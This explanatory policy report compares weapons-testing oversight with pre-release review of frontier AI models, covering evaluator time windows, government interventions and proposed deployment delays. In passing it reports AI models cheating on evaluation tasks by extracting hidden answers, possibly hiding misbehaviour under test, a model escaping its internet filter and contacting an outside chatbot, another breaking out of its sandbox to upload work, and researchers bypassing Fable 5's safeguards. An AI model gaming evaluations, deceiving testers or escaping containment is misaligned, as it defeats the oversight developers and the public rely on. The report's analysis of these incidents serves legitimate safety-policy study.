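On 27 May 2025 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts at DOT&E. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173.

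Remaining staff, who had an interest in opposing the cuts, told GAO that they had too many programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. By the end of July 2026 the department had also removed the office's public annual reports from its website, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren and other critics of the cuts, so outsiders have lost one way to judge the effects.

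In December 2025 Congress told the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. But the same act created an alternative pathway that exempts programmes from the initial operational test. The secretary may designate programmes for this pathway once the department has issued guidance, which was due in June 2026. The pathway also covers software programmes that began on or after 18 December 2025, along with their associated hardware. The director can't require advance approval of test plans on this pathway but has unrestricted access to the raw test data throughout a programme's life. The older rule still applied to other major programmes in September 2026.

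The new pathway may suit software, which changes too often for one big test to show much. Most new military AI will probably count as software, so under the pathway it won't have to pass the test that Congress requires of missiles. The secretary must report by December 2028 on whether the pathway works.

Programmes can also avoid scrutiny through a fast track for prototypes and weapons that should take no more than five years. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on this track, and its staff worried that the armed services might use it to escape testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programmes had entered the fast track with technology that was not ready.

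Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a person, go through a separate review. Under the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on them, three senior officials had to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The second review covered whether the weapon had performed reliably in realistic tests. The directive set no minimum time for either review, and the deputy defence secretary could waive the reviews for urgent military need.

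### Testing AI models like weapons

An AI law could copy the test director's powers fairly directly. An external evaluator would approve the developer's test plan in advance, see the raw results and send the same report to the developer and the regulator. The developer could comment on the report but not edit it. Keeping the developer's staff out of the tests would be harder, because few outsiders know how to get the best performance from the developer's newest model.

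A limited release to chosen customers resembles low-rate production, since testers can study the real product before many people depend on it. Judging by the Patriot missile, such a stage can last for years if nothing forces a final decision. A law could prevent this by capping the number of users and the number of months the release can last.

The two cost baselines in the Nunn-McCurdy Act would also be worth copying. If a developer compares each model's dangerous abilities only with those of the previous model, a series of small increases might never trigger a review. Also comparing each model with a fixed earlier one would catch the combined increase.

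Most reviews would probably end in approval, even if the law presumed the opposite. By the time of a review, the developer will have spent a great deal on the model, and its leaders can certify that the model is essential almost as easily as a defence secretary can certify a weapons programme. Approval would be harder to get with a signature alone if the law set a condition that an outsider can check, such as the repair of a named fault. A high approval rate would be less worrying if developers often added safeguards or lost earlier permissions after a review, as Sentinel lost its Milestone B approval.

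Two years of paperwork would make no sense for a model that its developer will replace within months. A rule that deployment must wait until testing is complete needs no fixed delay, but the length of the wait would depend on how many testers are available. If a small office had to clear every frontier model, developers would soon call it a bottleneck and ask for exemptions. Fees like those that drug companies pay the FDA would help hire more testers, but they wouldn't protect the office from job cuts like the FDA's in 2025. A legal minimum number of testers would be harder to evade than a duty to request enough money, which would let the executive decide how much is enough.

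## How much time frontier model reviews get

Outside evaluators usually get between three working days and four weeks to examine a frontier model before its public release. The developer normally decides how long they have and sets the launch date. Some of these periods appear in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, and others in the evaluators' own reports. The blogger miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect the published figures for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, then spot-checked and corrected them.

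### Access before release

METR, a non-profit research organisation, tests how well AI models can act on their own. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks. The table shows how long each had with some recent models, according to miclchen, along with a rough conversion to working days.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time with the model | Working days |
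|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

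GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented review of any recent model. METR confirms that it received the model four weeks before release and actively worked on the review for three of them. It shared preliminary results on 1 August 2025 and OpenAI launched the model on 7 August, which left OpenAI less than a week to act on anything METR found.

The published periods are hard to compare. OpenAI's system card listed 15 days of outside work on its o3 and o4-mini models, while METR wrote of "only three weeks". Reviewers also don't necessarily test for the whole time they have access. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Developers often don't disclose the review period, so the published ones may not be typical.

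Much less is public about the models of late 2026. In its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists the versions and documents it received but not the dates or length of its access. The figures therefore can't show whether reviews grew shorter as models became more capable.

### The European standard of 20 business days

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning very large-scale dangers. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how they can do so. An appendix, as quoted by miclchen, describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

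Developers don't have to sign the code. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that signatories who follow it comply with the act, which reduces their paperwork and legal uncertainty. Signatories also promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

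Every review in the table took less than 20 business days, or four weeks. The UK institute had three business days with Claude Opus 4.6. METR's review of GPT-5 came closest. Exactly 20 weekdays passed between METR's first access on 10 July and the launch, but it is unclear whether METR could use the model on all of them.

These shortfalls aren't necessarily breaches. GPT-4.5 came out before the code existed, and the word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Repeating an existing test on a slightly improved model takes less time than inventing a new one. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, makes a similar allowance by calling 20 business days "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

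The quoted sentence also describes how long an evaluation should take and some of the work required, but it doesn't specify what happens to the launch if the evaluator needs longer. By comparison, a new drug stays off the market if the FDA's review runs late.

### What evaluators do with the time

METR mainly measures a model's time horizon. It gives the model software tasks that would take a skilled person different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5, METR also used an AI system to check the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately doing badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes many cases of cheating in that reasoning but little sign of strategic underperformance. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions to let METR judge whether METR's results might be misleading.

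Even with three weeks, METR did not assess GPT-5 for misuse, chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, or alignment, meaning whether the model reliably pursues the goals its developer intends. Lack of time may not be the reason, since METR specialises in other risks. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only partly covered the risk that a model might sabotage work inside the company that built it. METR thought a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer.

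METR's routine measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol became a research problem because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust and relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. With more time, an evaluator could repair the tasks so that cheating no longer worked and rerun them.

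More time would not have solved every problem. METR warned that future models might misbehave less in tests because they had learned to avoid detection. It thought ruling this out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional evaluations before release lack. OpenAI also had the legal right to block METR's conclusions about risk if they depended on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

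The UK institute tested models as research assistants in a simulated AI company, looking for attempts to sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The researchers also tested whether a model could tell the simulation from real use. If it can, its good behaviour in the simulation is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use, and the researchers may need to build a more convincing simulation.

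### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, "decided to not provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected new experiments to take a significant amount of time, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. Apollo received a first version of the model on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, but Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest.

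Apollo's decision not to give a verdict was probably better than giving a hurried one. Unlike the FDA, however, Apollo could not block a release, and the missing assessment did not delay Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* (2026) does cover many other tests, including ones for sabotage and evaluation awareness.

Short access seems to put new experiments at most risk, because standard tests are quicker to run. But standard tests may miss a new kind of fault. Some faults also appear only during long use. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model that worked on open-ended problems for long periods. Monitoring of internal use had revealed behaviour that the company's existing pre-deployment tests missed. Three days gives even a skilled evaluator little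 time to watch a model like that.

A developer can give evaluators more time without postponing the launch by sharing earlier checkpoints. Outside testers worked on GPT-4o from early March 2024, more than two months before its release, and saw versions from different stages of training. METR also had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, for seven days. However, the final model may behave differently. A sensible compromise would be to build and debug experiments on an early version, then repeat the important ones on the model the developer means to release. The second round would still need some time set aside before release.

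### Delays that companies imposed on themselves

Developers have sometimes held models back for much longer than these reviews took. In 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release and gave selected organisations access for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes "a striking leap" in test scores over Claude Opus 4.6. Holding back a model that is good at finding software flaws can give defenders time to repair them before attackers have a similar tool, even if the delay doesn't change anyone's mind about the release.

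OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 stopped training, so they affected public release only indirectly. The company paused in August because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and because it had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

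According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. During that time it strengthened and attacked its own research environments, monitored more of its training, and tightened the isolation of programs that run model-written code. Under the new system, an alert should reach staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and they should pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

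OpenAI ended the two-week pause but kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. It also kept many tasks involving Astra paused until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and required stronger safeguards. By 11 September, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. The pause seems to have affected how OpenAI prepared for the release more than its decision to release the model.

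The September pause began with a failure of the new precautions. On 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the internet address filter and contacted an outside chatbot. An alert came within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

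OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, as the company acknowledged in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming of the whole system before resuming.

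OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with more safeguards and no live internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The pause changed at least one decision, because OpenAI abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned a new run with better alignment. This fits the idea that a delay helps when new information arrives, since the company had learned that part of its safety argument was wrong and used the time to correct it.

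OpenAI judged for itself when the conditions were met. Three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. KSL does not report how serious they were or whether they existed on 1 October. If they did, an outside check before the restart might have found them.

Both pauses were shorter than the European standard for evaluating a single model, and both began only after something had gone wrong. A mandatory delay would give evaluators time before the first sign of trouble, when a company has the least reason to stop voluntarily.

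### What company policies promise

Company safety policies mostly make a release depend on safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the Critical level for cyber capability needs stronger protections. A company that has the protections ready can meet such a requirement without waiting. OpenAI's September proposal to require safety documents during training went further, but the company described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

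Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which had applied regardless of what its rivals did. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that in November the organisers of a public statement against the company cited that change.

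Anthropic's later conduct makes it hard to judge how much the change mattered. During OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports. But it later postponed training its next model and pledged the 14-day wait. A company can therefore slow down without a standing promise, but outsiders then have no commitment to hold it to when slowing down becomes expensive.

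OpenAI's statements about future pauses are similarly flexible. The company expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promises to work for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Neither statement specifies how many days evaluators will have with the next model.

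### Why companies hurry

Delay is a serious burden when developers release new models so quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a separate four-week review would have taken up more than a third of that time. OpenAI reports that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

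Developers also argue that the world needs powerful models for defence. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, saying that society will need aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents, though Pachocki also warned against making defence "an excuse for recklessness". This is a serious argument against a long delay for a model that would mainly help defenders, but it is much weaker for a model that its developer can't reliably contain.

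Competition makes it harder for one company to wait, because a developer that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to a less careful rival, leaving the public no safer. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause with other leading developers, but Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the companies may struggle to agree. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. President Trump opposed any slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was far ahead of China and would not be "putting on brakes".

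A legal minimum time for outside testing would weaken the competitive argument, because a company could wait without giving domestic rivals a head start. Companies also wouldn't have to negotiate a pause among themselves. If the law covered every model sold in the home market, it could keep foreign developers from getting a head start there too.

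## Government review windows for frontier models

Neither the United States nor the European Union guarantees outside testers a minimum period with a frontier model before its release. The closest American policy is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models, but it sets no minimum and developers can decline.

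### What the order provides

Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that deceives its users or helps someone make a pathogen isn't covered unless it also has advanced cyber capabilities.

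Federal agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model in development crosses the threshold and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "trusted partners". The developer would help choose these partners, who would use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public launch could come weeks after the partners get the model.

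The order doesn't specify which tests the government should run, who must read the results or what happens if they are bad. It gives no one new power to block a release, and it explicitly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Since a developer can skip the window or cut it short, the order doesn't create a deliberation delay.

LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window. Trump refused to sign that draft on 21 May and cancelled an Oval Office event with technology executives. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way. Some people in the industry had expected the final window to be longer than 30 days.

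### Nineteen days without Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different law to take a model off the market. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

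The Commerce Department responded with export controls, which usually restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

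The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

The nineteen days may have produced only a small gain. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, the new classifier blocked almost nothing that attackers couldn't get from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

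Testing before release did not prevent the shutdown. Anthropic reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The government still learned of a bypass within three days of release. A review window can reduce the number of bypasses discovered after release, but a government would also need some power to act once a model is out.

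### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned launch in June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices then asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

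About 20 companies got access to OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol preview on 26 June. The Information reported that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, as a preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI also objected to making such a process the long-term default, partly because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

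The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) mentions the tests and several meetings but no specific fault or repair, so it is hard to judge whether the extra time made the model safer. The preview did limit the damage an undiscovered fault could have done, because few companies had the model.

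### A framework the public can't read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. It did not release the document, the tests or the date when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Axios, quoted by Techdirt, reported that officials gave staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies an overview at the White House but did not plan to publish the text.

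In that account, developers can submit a model up to 30 days before its public release. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the model's release to trusted partners, which could be much earlier than its public release. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the administration changed the rule or the account is a simplification.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK AI Security Institute, which tests American models before release.

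*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework to be published. The White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. These developers arguably have the greatest need to know the rules in advance, because they can't take back a model's weights if the government objects after release.

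### Licensing without public criteria

Critics say the government now licenses frontier models without admitting it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, acknowledges that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do. The order promised a voluntary system, but ten days later the government forced Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI accepted limits it did not want; it could not easily refuse a request when a rival had just lost its main product.

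The think tank, which leans left and strongly opposes Trump, also worries about favouritism. It imagines a president who names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but refuses its Democratic counterpart, or who holds back a competitor of a company in which his family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two sides were in court over it. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects on more legal grounds that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency usually publishes a draft and answers comments.

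The administration rejects the description. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration wanted to test the security of new models before their wider release. A senior official told Politico that the government had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate over Fable 5 before it turned to export controls. There is also a reasonable case for keeping some tests secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on a published hacking test to stay below the threshold.

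However, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no approval exists.

The critics' strongest argument concerns the lack of published criteria. A developer can't repair a model to meet a standard it has never seen. Outsiders also can't bring new facts to a review if they don't know what the reviewers are examining, which removes one of the ways a delay might improve a decision. The Center for American Progress still accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

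### Laws that require a filing

State and European laws bind developers, but they mostly require documents rather than a waiting period. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report on each new frontier model before or at release, but no official has to read the report first. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any outside testing. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach.

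California allows a developer to publish its report and launch its model at the same time. By contrast, a company that files to sell shares must normally wait 20 days, even if no regulator looks at the filing. California could create a delay by requiring the report some weeks before release.

The EU's AI Act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes a set amount of computing. The European code's standard of 20 business days doesn't delay the launch either.

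The Commission has stronger powers than the American states. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Developers still don't need approval before launch, so if the Commission does nothing, the model goes on sale and any restriction comes after people have started using it.

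### Proposals for a stronger review

Members of Congress had made three major proposals by early December 2026, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as the FDA must approve a new drug. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers might struggle to predict which models the regulator would block.

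The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could study a model during training, which might give them months of access without delaying its launch. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Anthropic kept releasing models every 73 days, the interval between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it could release seven more in that time.

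Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body with a 30-day review. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to any model that "materially" advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The partners could test the model and its safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. The promise sets no minimum period for early access, and Anthropic presumably decides which advances are material. The company also wants regulation to apply the same rules to all frontier developers.

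The Atlantic Council focuses on emergencies. It wants the government to publish the criteria for restricting a model, the notice period for developers and the appeals process. The federal testing centre would review models, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could enforce a restriction only after a written finding by the centre. In an emergency, the government would need to document broad, ongoing harm and inform congressional committees within 48 hours. The restriction would end after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

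The Fable 5 shutdown lasted only nineteen days, so the 30-day limit would never have applied. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have challenged the evidence at once instead of negotiating in private.

| Rule or proposal | What starts it | Who reviews | Minimum wait before release | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A developer volunteers a model | Federal agencies | None | Release goes ahead |
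| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Release of a new frontier model | Nobody beforehand | None | Release goes ahead |
| EU AI Act | Training passes a computing threshold | European Commission, if it chooses | None | Release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's June promise | A material advance relevant to national security | Government partners | None | Release goes ahead |
| Atlantic Council's emergency order | Broad, ongoing harm from a released model | Federal testing centre | None | Restriction ends after 30 days |
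| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | New federal regulator | Until approval | Release stays blocked |

Only the MONITOR Act would make every covered developer wait, and how long they waited would depend on how quickly the regulator acted. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has criticised the opposite rule, under which a developer may release a model if the review runs late and can therefore gain by stalling. But if developers can't release a model until the regulator responds, an understaffed office can hold up harmless models for months without ever rejecting them.

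### What a small office can do in 30 days

The federal testing centre would be the obvious reviewer for most of these plans, though it can't itself restrict a model. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial systems. By May 2026 the centre had completed 40 evaluations and had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

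Its operating budget is $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants it to have more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a centre able to handle extreme risks from frontier models would need $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The present budget is between a tenth and a quarter of that annual cost. A bipartisan House draft would authorise $100 million a year, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

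The centre has also had trouble keeping its leaders. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). By November the "tiny" centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

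A longer window can't make up for too few testers. Suppose ten people test models, each works 21 days a month, and a proper review takes 60 days of one person's work. They have 210 working days a month, enough for three and a half reviews. If developers submit four models a month, the backlog grows by one model every two months. Extending the window from 30 to 60 days would help with the first few models, but the backlog would keep growing at the same rate. To stop that, the centre would have to hire more people, do shorter reviews or examine fewer models.

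In June and July, the centre showed that it can handle urgent cases. It tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards during the nineteen-day shutdown, and its researchers, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. It also ran the extra tests on GPT-5.6 within two weeks. But both reviews focused on cybersecurity, and both companies were eager for a quick answer. Testing for deception or sabotage would probably take longer, especially if the testers had to design new experiments.

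Developers can supply some of the capacity that government reviewers lack. OpenAI sent experts to Washington, and Anthropic has promised staff and a large amount of computing power for government testing. But this help makes the reviewer depend on the company under review, which could withdraw its staff or steer the testers towards easier questions.

A bigger budget wouldn't protect the centre from political pressure. Reuters relayed a report that Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross to help run the centre around April. These two White House officials lead the offices that asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that centre officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Testers may hesitate to dispute a restriction if the people who asked for it also supervise their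 work.

Giving the centre more power could also leave it with less information. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing test results voluntarily if those results can trigger a restriction. It therefore argues that the threshold for a review shouldn't depend on what companies choose to disclose. Under the June order, however, the government can access a model before release only if the developer consents.

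## Delays before a developer uses its own model

By the time a government reviews a model before its public release, the developer's own staff may have been using it for months. According to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic gave employees the first version of Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026, and the public still didn't have it four months later. A delay that applies only to public release doesn't cover this internal use, so several people have proposed delays before staff may use a new model for their work or to help build the next one.

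### Why a gate at release can come too late

Testing before public release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys, but a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that thieves could steal the weights and that an employee could secretly misuse the model. An AI agent with goals nobody intended could also sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. METR still wanted tests before release, but it asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. A delay before staff use would do little to prevent theft, because thieves can take the weights as soon as they exist.

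Developers have sometimes deployed a model internally before external safety tests finished. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies whether these tests had finished before broad internal deployment. One company replied that its external tests for scheming, cyber-offence and situational awareness had finished by then, while another said its external tests finished afterwards.

In July 2026 OpenAI had trouble with a long-running model and paused staff access to it. The episode shows both the danger of internal use and its value as a test. OpenAI reports that in one case the model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one and uploaded its work to GitHub, a website for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at that point. A delay before public release would not have prevented this, but the company discovered such behaviour only through internal use. If a rule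 keeps staff away from a new model, testers will have to give it equally long and realistic tasks, or the company will find these faults later.

### A waiting period for each checkpoint

The most detailed proposal is Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026). Before staff could use a new checkpoint for anything except safety testing, the developer would have to file its hash with an auditor and wait X calendar days. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the developer can't file one checkpoint and later use another in its place. The auditor doesn't need its own copy of the weights, which someone could steal.

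A legislature would initially set X at 10 days and might later raise it to 90. Wang expects more capable models to have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies work together, a task runs for a long time or the model keeps memories.

The rule would cover a whole model family as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A fixed minimum level of capability would exempt harmless models. A model whose improvement was too small to trigger the wait wouldn't become the new baseline, so small improvements would add up until one of them triggered the rule. Comparing costs with the original estimate reveals gradual overruns in weapons programmes in much the same way. A developer that wrongly said its model wasn't covered would face a penalty, which Wang doesn't specify.

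Training could continue during the wait, because Wang doesn't count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use. She considered also blocking the training of the next checkpoint, but developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, since each one would stop the run. Training methods would also improve during the pause, so capabilities could jump when training resumed. The drawback of letting training continue is that testers study a version the developer is already improving.

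In an emergency, the auditor could let staff use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident. In Wang's example, a model is already causing damage, and its developer has just trained a patched model that could counter it. A standards body or the legislature would then have to confirm or revoke the auditor's permission within a set number of days.

### One checkpoint's calendar

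Suppose a developer is training Heron, a new model family that the rule covers, while its staff work with an older model, Egret. The developer files three checkpoints in March.

| Checkpoint | Filed | Staff may use it from (10-day wait) | Staff may use it from (90-day wait) |
|---|---|---|---|
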